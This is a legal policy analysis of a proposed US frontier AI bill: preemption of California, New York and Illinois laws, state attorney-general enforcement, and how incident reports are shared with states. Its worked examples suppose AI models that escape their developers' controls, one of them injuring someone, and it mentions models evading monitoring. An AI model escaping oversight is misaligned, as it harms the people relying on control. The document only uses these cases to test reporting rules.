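A state without an approved plan loses much more. Illinois once required workers at hazardous waste sites to get a state licence, partly to protect the workers and partly to protect the public. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced the licensing rules insofar as they regulated workplace safety, because Illinois had not submitted a plan. Their additional purpose of protecting the public did not exempt them. A state AI reporting law that served both safety and consumer protection would face the same problem under a similar federal statute.

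The Secretary can withdraw approval, but the process is slow. In April 2022 the Labor Department proposed to reconsider Arizona's approval because the state had failed to adopt several federal standards. Arizona then adopted them, and the department dropped the proposal in February 2023. The threat of withdrawal worked, but it took ten months, and AI can change a lot in that time.

The bigger problem is deciding which state's plan applies, since a frontier model is available in every state, while a warehouse is in only one. If authority depended on where a developer has its headquarters, California would supervise OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for the whole country, while Illinois would supervise hardly anyone. If it depended on where users are, every state with an approved plan would supervise every developer, preserving the duplication that supporters of a federal law want to remove.

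The Clean Air Act fits even less well, although Trahan's June FAQ named it as a model. The Environmental Protection Agency sets limits on pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes an implementation plan to meet them. The state decides how much of the reduction should come from power stations, factories or traffic. Once the agency approves the plan, both the state and the federal government can enforce it. If a state doesn't submit an adequate plan, the agency must write one within two years.

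States have a substantial role in this system because they know their own roads and factories, and because someone has to divide the reductions among thousands of sources. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours requires no such division, and New York could not write a better plan for carrying it out than Illinois could.

The Clean Air Act's approach to new cars is a more useful model here because carmakers, like AI developers, sell the same product across the country. The Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but it lets California do so with a federal waiver, and other states may adopt California's standards unchanged. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules. A frontier AI law could likewise let one state go beyond the federal reporting duties and let the others adopt its version. The system's weakness is that it depends on federal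 waivers. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions revoking three of California's, and the state sued.

Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), the Federal Trade Commission writes the rules, and states have no role in writing or administering them. State attorneys general can sue companies that break the rules if the violation threatens their state's residents, but they must normally notify the Commission first. The Commission may join the suit. While the Commission has its own case pending against a company, states may not start new suits against that company over the same violations.

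Federal and state officials can also sue together. In 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle claims by the Commission and New York's attorney general that YouTube had collected children's data without parental consent. New York received $34 million of the settlement, and had helped enforce a national rule without having to create its own privacy agency.

### What section 4(j) gives state attorneys general

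Section 4(j) of the FRONTIER Act follows COPPA fairly closely. A state attorney general who has opted in to receive federal reports may sue a developer for breaking the Act's transparency and reporting rules. The state can seek an injunction and the Act's penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. COPPA lists injunctions and compensation for residents but does not mention civil penalties, so the text of the FRONTIER Act gives states a stronger power.

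The state must send the US Attorney General and the Under Secretary a notice and a copy of its complaint before it sues, or at the same time if earlier notice is not feasible. The US Attorney General may then intervene, be heard on any issue in the case and appeal. Section 5 gives states a similar power to enforce the duties of very large developers. A federally licensed verifier may also refer violations of that section to the state attorneys general who have opted in, which could spare a state some of the technical investigation.

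While a federal suit is pending, subparagraph (D) also bars states from suing the same developer over the same violations. If a state sued first, subparagraph (E) stays the part of its case that overlaps with the later federal suit. COPPA has the bar but not the stay. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that opted-in attorneys general can enforce the penalties but mentions neither limit.

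The House of Representatives text has several gaps that would matter in practice:

- **The wrong cross-reference.** Subparagraph (D) applies when the US Attorney General sues "under subparagraph (A)", but subparagraph (A) is about suits by states. Read literally, the bar never takes effect. The matching clause in section 5 cites the right provision, so a court would probably correct the mistake. Congress should replace "subparagraph (A)" with "paragraph (2)".
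- **Opting in.** State attorneys general may opt in "pursuant to" the Under Secretary's regulations, but the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" write them and sets no deadline. An Under Secretary who wanted to keep states out could argue that nobody can opt in until the regulations exist. A right to opt in by letter would solve this.
- **Registration.** The bar and the stay apply only to suits under section 4(j). The $10,000 daily penalty for failing to register is in section 4(k), so a state and the federal government could both sue over the same missing statement.
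- **Several states at once.** Nothing stops ten attorneys general from suing over the same late report, and the bill does not say how they would divide the penalty or whether a state could keep it.

Unlike COPPA, the bill also does not require an attorney general to show harm to the state's residents. A developer would probably object that a state with no stake in an incident lacks standing to sue in federal court.

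*Printz* gives developers another argument. The Court objected that the Brady Act left the execution of federal law to local officers whom the president did not control, and a developer could say the same about a state attorney general collecting federal penalties. But Congress had ordered the sheriffs in *Printz* to act, whereas these attorneys general would volunteer, and Congress has let states enforce various federal laws for decades. The president's lawyers would also keep considerable control through the federal right to intervene and the power to stay a state's case.

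### Example: a report filed 20 days late

Suppose Congress has enacted the July text and all its duties are in force. On Monday, March 5, 2029, a large frontier developer in San Francisco learns that one of its models has escaped its controls. Nobody is hurt. The developer owes the Under Secretary a report by Thursday, March 8, but files it on March 28. California's attorney general has opted in and notices that the report was late.

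In April, California sues under section 4(j). It claims that the report was 20 days late, which exposes the developer to a penalty of up to $20 million. It also claims that the developer ignored the containment procedures in its own safety framework, which is a separate violation because the Act requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. California sends the required notices to Washington.

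In June the US Attorney General files a separate suit over the late report but does not mention the framework, so California's claims on the two issues now proceed differently.

| What the US Attorney General does | California's claim about the late report | California's claim about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no action, or joins California's suit | Continues | Continues |
| Sues separately over the late report | Stops while the federal suit is pending | Continues |
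| Later drops the federal suit without a ruling on the merits | Resumes | Continues |
| Settles the federal suit for $200,000, with a final judgment | Uncertain | Probably continues |

Settlement is the hardest case. The Act lifts the stay if a court dismisses the federal claim "without a binding resolution on the merits". A final judgment on agreed terms is probably a binding resolution, so this provision probably would not apply. But the stay would end anyway, because it lasts only while the federal suit is pending. The developer would then argue that it had already paid for the violation and that one federal penalty could not be collected twice. California would reply that it had not agreed to the settlement and that Congress had only paused the state's claim. The developer has the better argument, because both governments were enforcing the same federal duty.

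A federal administration that disliked state enforcement could therefore sue over a violation, settle for 1 per cent of the maximum penalty and very possibly end the state's case. California would have no guaranteed way to object, because the Act gives the federal government a right to join a state's suit but states no right to join a federal one.

The Clean Air Act deals with this problem in its rules on suits by private citizens. A government suit blocks a citizen's suit only if the government "is diligently prosecuting" it, and the citizen has a right to join a government suit in federal court. Congress could copy both rules into section 4(j). Developers would still be protected from duplicate penalties, but a federal suit that existed mainly to protect them would no longer stop the states.

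If SB 53 had survived, California might also want to sue under it. The federal bar and stay would not apply, because they cover only suits under the FRONTIER Act. But an escape that injured nobody is usually not a reportable incident under SB 53. California could more easily sue the developer for violating its framework, since SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their frameworks. The developer might then face both federal and state penalties for the same conduct.

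### Do the states have the people?

Federal and state agencies together have about 1,850 workplace safety inspectors for more than 8 million workplaces, and Washington could not easily cover them alone. Frontier AI reporting involves a much smaller workload. If 15 large developers each send a risk summary every three months, an office receives 60 a year. One person could read them all, but noticing what is missing from them takes unusual expertise.

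New York has made a reasonable start. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the new office in the Department of Financial Services that will run separate channels for incidents and internal-use summaries. The department has more than a thousand staff. Since 2017 it has required banks and insurers to report serious cybersecurity events within 72 hours, and it has fined companies that broke its cybersecurity rules. That experience with urgent reports is useful, but it does not qualify the department's staff to judge whether a model can evade its developer's monitoring.

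The RAISE Act also gives the office a secure source of money by requiring large developers to pay its direct and indirect costs in proportionate shares. If the office hired 20 people at a full cost of $250,000 each, the total would be $5 million a year, or about $333,000 for each of 15 developers. Each developer has more than $500 million in revenue, so the charge would be less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue. New York can probably afford the office it needs, although state pay scales may make it hard to recruit people the developers also want to hire.

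California's position looks weaker. The state gave the reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. The office also coordinates the state's cybersecurity centre, so it has some relevant experience. But SB 53 charges developers no fee, and the office has to compete for money in the ordinary state budget. The Act also sets up a consortium to design a public computing platform called CalCompute, according to the legislative analysis in California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). This might eventually bring AI researchers into state service, but the Act does not assign the consortium to review incident reports.

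Neither statute sets a minimum number of technical staff, so the size of the two teams will depend on later budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute gives a rough idea of what serious technical oversight costs. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. A state reporting office could manage with far less because, unlike the institute, it does not have to test models itself. It still seems unlikely that three states could each build even a fifth of that team while the Under Secretary, the licensed verifiers and the developers recruit from the same small group of people.

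State plans like those used for workplace safety are a poor fit for frontier AI. They would spread scarce experts across several offices that read almost the same documents, and a federal official would have to check that each office was as good as the federal one. CSIS argues that Congress should build on what states have learned from their experiments. Congress can do this by copying the states' best rules into federal law, without asking each state to administer its own version.

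Enforcement by attorneys general suits the field much better. Many reporting violations can be proved with dates and documents, and a lawyer does not need to understand neural networks to show that a report due on March 8 arrived on March 28. Cases about whether a company followed its framework are harder, but a state can hire outside experts for the few that reach court. Attorneys general would also give the public some protection if the federal office neglected its work, as long as Congress fixed the rules on opting in and on weak federal settlements.

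States that want their own technical staff should share them. Since their offices may already share incident reports with other government bodies, California, New York and Illinois could pay for one joint team to read all the reports, while each attorney general decides separately whether to sue. Congress could offer a grant to support the team on the condition that the team use the federal report format. The grant would not violate *Printz*, because any state could refuse the money.

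## Should states receive the reports that the federal government collects?

State attorneys general and emergency offices need information about AI incidents and dangers to sue over late reports and prepare for emergencies. While SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 remain in force, developers must report incidents and internal risks directly to state offices. If federal law displaces those duties, the federal reports become the states' main source of non-public information about frontier AI.

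The remaining sources would give states little information. States could still read published frameworks and redacted audits, listen to employees, and receive a data-breach notice if an intruder had also taken users' records. An attorney general can subpoena a company, but has to learn of a problem before knowing what to ask for. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would report on incidents once a year, starting by January 1, 2028, but only to Congress and the President, and only in anonymized totals.

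The aftermath of *Gobeille* suggests that states should not rely on Justice Breyer's proposal that a federal agency collect data for them. In December 2020, more than four years after the decision, Congress told the Labor Department to design a standard format for health claims data, but only for employers' health plans that chose to report.

Other federal AI proposals would give states less than the FRONTIER Act. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill would require developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Commerce could share the reports with intelligence agencies and law enforcement, and would have to notify congressional leaders of the gravest incidents within 48 hours. The recipients include no governor or state emergency office. Anthropic's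 draft bill would also send incident reports to Commerce, and would override some state incident-reporting laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The many states without a frontier law would benefit from receiving federal reports regardless of what happens with preemption. Under the federal floor that Trahan plans, California's 15-day incident rule might not survive, so access to the reports would matter more to California than to New York or Illinois.

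### One report's route through the FRONTIER Act

Suppose Congress has enacted the July text and section 9(b) has displaced SB 53's incident rule. A developer in San Francisco finds that an intruder has copied a model's weights. It files a report through a confidential channel that the Under Secretary must set up. Under the House of Representatives text, the developer reports the date, why the event is a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary can require more by regulation, so the report could be a few lines long or a full account of the weakness the intruder exploited.

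Section 4(g)(3) requires the Under Secretary to limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information", but section 4(i) lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the same reports. A reluctant Under Secretary could withhold reports by arguing that "personnel" means federal staff, or that Ohio has no need to know about a theft in California. The states have the better argument, because section 4(i) would otherwise have very little effect. However, the Act sets no deadline for forwarding reports, so an Under Secretary could send them once a quarter and still claim to have complied.

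If California's attorney general has opted in, the state eventually receives the report. It apparently receives the full version, because the Act's redaction rules apply to documents that developers publish. The attorney general may then show the report to anyone state law allows, because the need-to-know rule binds only the Under Secretary.

California's incident reports currently go to the Office of Emergency Services, which cannot opt in because it is not an attorney general. New York's Department of Financial Services cannot opt in for the same reason. Illinois would lose less, because its attorney general and its emergency management agency both already receive incident reports. Utah's failed HB 286 would have made the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy the recipient, according to Broadband Breakfast.

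California's emergency office would therefore have to get the report from the attorney general. The two offices will usually cooperate, but the governor controls the emergency office, and voters elect the attorney general separately, as they do in most states. If the attorney general never opted in, the governor would have no right to any federal report.

One provision of the Act might get information to a state without going through the federal government. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction". That could be the state police, but the developer could choose the FBI instead.

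Section 4(i) is also too broad in one respect, because the opt-in covers reports that members of the public, including a developer's own staff, make through the confidential channel. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that employees who use the channel have no protection from dismissal afterwards. If every state opted in, an engineer's name could reach fifty offices, and the July text gives the engineer no way to stop that.

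### Who sees the unredacted text?

State access differs from one document to the next.

| Document | Under Secretary | Opted-in attorney general | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report or internal-use summary | Full text | Apparently the full text | Nothing |
| Safety framework or report on a new model | Full text | Public version | Redacted version |
| Yearly compliance audit | Probably the full text | Redacted copy | Redacted copy and summary |
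| Verifier's regular assessment | Full text | Unclear | Redacted copy and summary |
| Verifier's urgent supplemental report | Full text | Apparently the full text | Nothing |

It is unclear whether states would receive full or redacted copies of the verifiers' regular assessments of very large developers. Section 5(k) lets state attorneys general opt in to receive "reports pursuant to subsections (f) and (i)". The verifier's original report under subsection (f) has no redactions, so a state could claim the complete document. But section 5(j) requires the developer to send opted-in attorneys general a redacted copy, and section 5(n) limits access to unredacted assessments to the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General.

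Developers probably have the better argument. Section 5(j) also lets an attorney general who has opted in challenge a redaction as too broad, a right of little use to an official who already has the full text. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes state access to reports only under section 4, so it does not help.

A verifier must write a supplemental report within seven days of deciding, for example, that a developer's safeguards are no longer adequate. Section 5(k) covers these reports, but no provision calls for a redacted version. A state might therefore receive the most alarming reports in full and the routine ones only in redacted form.

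Section 5(m) allows redactions "only to the extent reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, a developer's risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. These grounds are sensible for withholding text from the public but less so for withholding it from a state attorney general, who would need a description of a developer's risk-prevention mechanisms to judge whether they had failed.

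An attorney general who objects to a redaction can ask the Under Secretary to review it, and the Under Secretary must do so within 30 days. The Act does not expressly order the developer to restore the text if the Under Secretary agrees with the state. But an improper redaction would still violate section 5(j) and expose the developer to daily penalties, so most developers would restore the text. The audits under section 4 have no such review procedure.

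### What public-records laws would do to the copies

The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone obtain a federal agency's records unless an exemption applies. Section 5(r) of the FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials once they reach the Under Secretary. Section 4 has no such exemption, so whether incident reports and internal-use summaries stay confidential would depend on FOIA's general exemptions.

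Exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) would probably protect most of the reports. FOIA exempts confidential commercial information, and in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) the Supreme Court held that this category includes information a company customarily keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. A confidential reporting channel provides that assurance. But a developer would have to rely on a judge's view of each document, and the agency might decide to release a report even if an exemption applied.

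The need-to-know rule in section 4(g)(3) does not create a FOIA exemption. Since 2009, FOIA has required any new statute that creates an exemption to cite section 552(b)(3) of title 5, but section 5(r) cites only section 552. A court would very probably apply section 5(r) anyway because its instruction is plain, but adding "(b)(3)" would remove the doubt.

FOIA binds only federal agencies. Once a report reaches a state government such as California's or Illinois's, that state's public-records law applies. California's SB 53 exempts the reports developers submit under it from public disclosure, but the exemption might not cover a copy of a federal report. California would have other grounds for refusing a request, since its records law protects investigation files held by the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services. New York can withhold trade secrets whose release would cause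 substantial competitive injury and records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety.

Section 5(r) would give states little additional help in withholding the reports. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not forbid it to release them. Illinois's public records law exempts information that federal law specifically prohibits officials from disclosing, but section 5(r) does not prohibit disclosure, so the state would have to find another exemption.

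Even a federal secrecy clause can leave some copies of a document unprotected. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009), a county refused to release its digital maps, citing a federal statute on critical infrastructure information. A California appeals court ruled against the county because the federal protection covered information that local governments received from the Department of Homeland Security, and the county had submitted these maps itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would send some documents directly to attorneys general. A clause that protected only material "shared by the Under Secretary" would not cover those documents.

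### Chemicals and cyberattacks: three federal models

Congress has created several information-sharing systems for dangerous industries. The three below differ mainly in whether a state receives reports automatically, must request them, or sees only a summary.

| Federal law | How states get information | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (1986) | Companies report to states directly | Companies may withhold a chemical's name from inventories, but not from emergency notices |
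| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 14 (as amended in 2016) | States ask the Environmental Protection Agency | States must sign an agreement; wrongful disclosure is a crime |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) | States receive anonymized information, not the reports | Reports are exempt from federal and state records laws |

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It requires companies that store large amounts of hazardous chemicals to send yearly inventories to a state commission, a local planning committee and the local fire department. If a dangerous chemical escapes, they must notify the state and local bodies immediately. The Act also leaves state reporting laws in force.

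A company that wants to keep a chemical's name secret must give the name to the Environmental Protection Agency and justify the secrecy. A governor can ask the agency for the name if the state agrees to protect it as carefully as the agency does, and may then share it only with state employees.

Direct reporting works only if someone uses the reports. In April 2013, a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The company had reported its ammonium nitrate to state and local officials, but the volunteer firefighters did not understand how it might explode. In 2014 the state's attorney general decided that Texas could withhold such inventories from the public. California faces a similar risk, because a busy emergency office could fail to read an incident report.

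Section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act puts more conditions on access. Before 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency generally could not give states the trade secrets that chemical companies submitted. It now must do so when a state asks in writing, needs the information to administer or enforce a law, and has an agreement to keep it secret. The state must also have the legal authority to keep it secret, so its public-records law has to allow this. In an emergency, a firefighter or public health official can get the information first and sign the confidentiality agreement later.

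This approach protects secrets well but handles incidents poorly. A state environmental agency can ask what a factory uses because it knows the factory exists, but a state would not know to ask about an AI model that recently escaped unless someone had told it.

The federal law most similar to the FRONTIER Act's incident rules is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Once a final rule takes effect, power companies, hospitals and other critical businesses will have to report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. CISA must pass each report to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. States have no right to see the reports, although CISA is supposed to share anonymized warnings and trends with them.

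That Act protects companies much more than the FRONTIER Act does. It expressly exempts reports from state public-records laws as well as FOIA. It also generally stops federal and state regulators from punishing a company based on information they learned only from its report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who opts in receives both the reports and the power to sue. A developer's lawyers will therefore draft each report knowing that any of fifty attorneys general might sue, and the engineers who read it may learn less.

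### Security and emergency response

The security objection to sharing the reports with states is that each additional office storing them raises the chance of a breach. Suppose each office has a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in any year, and the breaches are independent. Adding three state offices to the one federal office raises the yearly chance of at least one breach from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, and adding fifty raises it to about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99^51). The 1 per cent is a guess, but a hostile government looking for the weakest office would make the real odds worse.

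Recent experience does not clearly show that either level of government protects sensitive data better. In June 2022, California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, accidentally exposed personal details of about 192,000 applicants for concealed-weapon permits. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, that held chemical plants' security information. Keeping every report in one federal office also lets attackers find them all in one place.

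The case for sharing reports with the states is strongest when an incident threatens people. Local engineers, state police and National Guard cyber teams would do much of the defensive work if thieves planned to use a stolen model against water systems. These defenders would need to know what the model could do, which equipment the thieves might attack and how soon. They could do their work without knowing how the thieves had entered the developer's network, which is the detail most useful to another thief.

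Many reports would require no state response. If nobody knows where stolen model weights have gone, for example, a state emergency office can do little except watch for unusual attacks. Congress can therefore separate the warning, which should go out quickly and widely, from the full report, which fewer people need.

### Terms for sharing

The following clause would replace section 4(i), the opt-in for reports under section 5(k), and section 5(r):

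> (1) A Governor may designate one State office to receive reports under this Act, whether or not the State's attorney general has opted in. (2) If a critical safety incident may endanger life, health or essential services in a State, the Under Secretary shall warn the designated office within 24 hours of receiving the report and include the facts needed to protect the public. (3) Within 7 days of receiving any report under section 4(g), 4(h), 5(f) or 5(i), the Under Secretary shall notify designated offices and opted-in attorneys general, and let their named staff read it in full on a secure Federal system if the State has agreed to protect it. (4) The Under Secretary may withhold from a State only the name of an individual who reported in confidence, or a passage that would help a person steal or misuse a model, and shall explain each omission. (5) Except for versions that this Act requires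 a developer to publish, these reports, all copies of them, and all warnings and notes about them are exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, United States Code, and under any State or local public-records law, whoever supplied them. No official may release them except to enforce this Act or protect the public.

Paragraph (1) would let California keep using its Office of Emergency Services. It would not change the attorney general's separate right to opt in, so a dispute between the two officials could not cut the whole state off from the reports.

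The 24-hour period in paragraph (2) starts when the Under Secretary receives the report. Since a developer has 72 hours to file, a state might wait four days for a warning. Congress could require developers to alert the designated office directly in an emergency, as chemical companies must, but a developer often won't know which state is in danger. The Under Secretary may not know either, and would then have to warn every state.

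Paragraph (3) borrows the confidentiality agreement from the chemical law but does not require a state to request reports it may not know exist. Having states read the reports on a federal system avoids storing fifty copies. However, it also lets federal officials see what each state has read, which could reveal an investigation, and an unfriendly administration could cut off access. State attorneys general will reasonably want the right to keep a copy when they are preparing a suit.

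Developers would object most to paragraph (4), because states could read trade secrets and descriptions of safeguards that section 5(m) lets developers remove from public versions. The agreement in paragraph (3) reduces the risk of wrongful disclosure. Congress could reduce it further by making such disclosure a crime, as it did for chemical secrets.

A state might challenge paragraph (5) as federal interference with its own records law, but the challenge would probably fail. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law that restricts how states release drivers' personal information, because the law did not make states pass laws or help regulate private citizens. A state that disliked the secrecy rule could also decline to receive the reports.

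Journalists would have a stronger objection. If the Under Secretary ignored a series of serious incidents, state officials could read the evidence but could not publish it simply to expose the neglect. Congress could let each report's exemption expire after five years unless the Under Secretary found a specific passage still dangerous. By then most of the technical details would be obsolete, and the public could learn whether anyone had acted on the report.

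## What happens if federal law displaces state rules and then weakens?

Sharing federal reports with the states helps only while developers still have to file them. A preemptive statute combines a federal duty on companies with a bar on state duties, and the Constitution does not require the two to last equally long. An agency can narrow the duty, Congress can let it lapse, or officials can stop enforcing it, while the bar still blocks the state rules that would have filled the gap.

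The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the July text of the FRONTIER Act matches preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies". The subjects do match, since the Act imposes duties in all three areas where section 9(b) preempts state law. But the preemption and the duties start at different times and apply to different companies.

The harm from such a mismatch depends on the meaning of the disputed word "new" in section 9(b). If the word spares laws that predate the Act, then SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 remain as a backup, and states lose only the power to respond with further laws. Under the sponsors' reading, which the following examples assume, the Act preempts those existing laws too.

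Congress might also be slow to repair a weakened statute. Bullock points out that passing AI laws has been much easier for states than for Congress. He feared that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would lock in an inadequate 2026 framework indefinitely.

### The bar would start before most of the duties

Section 9 has no start date. In *Gozlon-Peretz v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court restated the ordinary rule that a federal law takes effect on the day it is enacted unless Congress clearly directs otherwise. If the president signed the Act on July 1, 2027, state duties in the three subjects would therefore stop applying that day, but most of the federal duties in the House text would start later.

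| Duty | States whose rule falls on July 1, 2027 | When the federal duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | California and New York; Illinois's rule would have started in 2028 | July 1, 2028 |
| Report on each new model | All three | July 1, 2027 |
| Report incidents | All three | When the Under Secretary opens a reporting channel, due by December 28, 2027 |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | All three | Same |
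| Yearly compliance audit | Illinois, whose rule would have started in 2028 | Developers must hire an auditor by July 1, 2028 |
| Registration | Probably New York and Illinois | July 1, 2028 |
| Assessment by a licensed verifier | None | One year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with room for a client |

The one-year gap in safety framework duties would have a limited effect on publication, because large developers have already published their frameworks and few would take them down. But they would have no statutory duty to follow them until July 2028, so a developer that ignored its own framework before then would probably face no penalty under state or federal law.

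The gap in incident reporting is shorter but more serious. The 72-hour reporting duty has no delayed start date, but a developer must report through the Under Secretary's channel, which may not exist for 180 days. Until the channel exists, the only federal incident duty that clearly works is the duty to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

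Congress has left a much longer gap before. Vermont's law on labelling genetically engineered food took effect on July 1, 2016. Four weeks later, President Obama signed a federal statute that immediately displaced the state law and gave the Department of Agriculture two years to write a national rule. The department finished about five months late and did not make compliance mandatory until January 1, 2022. For more than five years, food companies had neither a state nor a federal duty to disclose.

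### Coverage thresholds that can only rise

Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which developers the Act covers. This power applies to the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and to the revenue and spending figures that define large and very large developers. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. An increase can take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule appears and does not cancel obligations that arose earlier.

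There are good reasons to raise a threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations may become routine for companies whose models pose no unusual danger. Inflation also lowers the real value of thresholds set in dollars. Without the power to adjust these thresholds, the Under Secretary could end up reading hundreds of reports about harmless models.

But under section 3(f), the Under Secretary must also consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer in 2030 could match a 2027 model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 1.25 × 10^25. The Under Secretary could conclude that such models were dangerous and still have no power to cover them.

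Courts would provide some protection against a reckless increase in the thresholds. The Act requires thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, so a state could argue that a rule exempting one of them was arbitrary. The lawsuit would be slow, though, and judges tend to defer to agencies on technical predictions.

Section 9(d) defines an "artificial intelligence developer" without any compute, revenue or spending threshold. A company that leaves federal coverage is therefore still a developer, and section 9(b) still protects it from state rules. The extent of that protection depends on which threshold the Under Secretary raises.

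If the Under Secretary raises the spending threshold, the company's models are still frontier models and the bar on state law is unchanged. Raising the compute threshold, however, may narrow part of the bar. Because the Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, a state could argue that the bar no longer covers transparency or outside review for models below the new threshold. The developer would reply that section 9 refers to risks from "an AI model", suggesting that Congress did not want the bar to depend on size. The state has the better argument because it relies on an express definition.

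That argument would not restore state incident reporting. The bar on such state rules is not limited to catastrophic risk, so it would remain after the federal duty ended.

### If the Under Secretary does nothing

The Act sets several deadlines for the Under Secretary but attaches no consequence to missing them. Within 180 days of enactment, the office must write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, set the rules for licensing verifiers and open reporting channels. Section 9(b) applies whether or not the office does any of this.

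Late rules would affect some duties much more than others. Developers would still have to publish frameworks after a year, because section 4(a) lists the required topics, but no federal rule would set a minimum quality for them. The incident duty would be largely useless without a reporting channel. The duty to hire a verifier would not begin until the Under Secretary granted a licence, and the Act sets no deadline for that.

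Courts can help with some of these failures. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court explained that judges can order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, such as issuing a rule by a deadline. They can rarely order it to enforce the rule afterwards, because *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) established a presumption that courts may not review an agency's decision not to enforce. State attorneys general who had opted in could sue developers themselves, but only over federal duties that had taken effect.

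The federal programme could also be short of money. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the June draft authorized $100 million a year from 2027 through 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have run the programme. The July text authorizes no budget for the Under Secretary and provides for fees only to cover the cost of registration. Congress could decide each year whether to fund the office separately.

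Congress could also remove a federal rule and leave the bar on state rules in place. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent regulation with simple majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, and the agency may not issue a substantially similar one without new legislation. If Congress cancelled the minimum requirements for safety frameworks this way, neither the Under Secretary nor a state could easily replace them.

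Bullock makes a reasonable argument for accepting some of this risk. Even if the Commerce Department starts badly, he argues, it may be worth having the statutory powers ready for when a serious incident makes officials want to use them. That is a good reason to create the federal office early, but it doesn't justify ending the state duties before the office is working.

### Example: a developer leaves federal coverage

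A hypothetical developer in San Francisco earns $700 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. Its largest model used 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer counts as "large" under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but it is too small to need a licensed verifier. In this hypothetical timeline, the Act becomes law on July 1, 2027, and the Under Secretary meets every deadline.

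| Date | Event | Who receives a report? |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | The Act takes effect, and SB 53's reporting duties fall | The public still gets a report on each new model |
| September 13, 2027 | The developer learns that thieves used its stolen model in an attack that injured someone; the danger has passed | Nobody has to, because the federal channel does not exist; SB 53 would have required a report by September 28 |
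| December 28, 2027 | The Under Secretary opens the channel and issues minimum requirements for frameworks | The Under Secretary, for later incidents |
| July 1, 2028 | The framework, audit and registration duties begin | The Under Secretary and the public |
| August 1, 2029 | The Under Secretary publishes a final rule raising the compute threshold to 10^27 | No change yet |
| January 28, 2030 | The new threshold takes effect, and the developer leaves federal coverage | No federal office |
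| March 4, 2030 | One of the developer's models escapes its control and injures someone | Nobody has to |

In March 2030, SB 53 would still be on California's books with its own threshold of 10^26 operations. Its text would require a report of the escape within 15 days. But section 9(b) would prevent the state from enforcing that requirement, even though the federal government had decided the developer was too small to regulate.

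California would have a better chance of enforcing the rest of SB 53. It could argue that raising the compute threshold had narrowed "catastrophic risk" and so allowed the state to require a safety framework again. The developer would probably contest this and could leave its framework unpublished during the litigation.

If the Under Secretary had instead left the compute threshold alone and raised the spending threshold for large developers from $1 billion to $5 billion, the developer would still have to send the federal government incident reports and publish a report on each new model. It would no longer need a framework, an audit or a registration statement, or have to send summaries of the risks from internal use. Because its models would still be frontier models, California could not reimpose the framework or summary requirements. A change in the spending threshold could therefore do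 more lasting damage to state framework rules than a change in the compute threshold.

### The 2004 banking rule

Mortgage lending provides the best evidence of what can happen after a federal agency displaces stricter state rules. North Carolina passed a law against predatory home loans in 1999, and other states followed with limits on high fees, penalties for early repayment and loans that borrowers could not afford. In January 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, issued a rule exempting them from state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" their lending powers.

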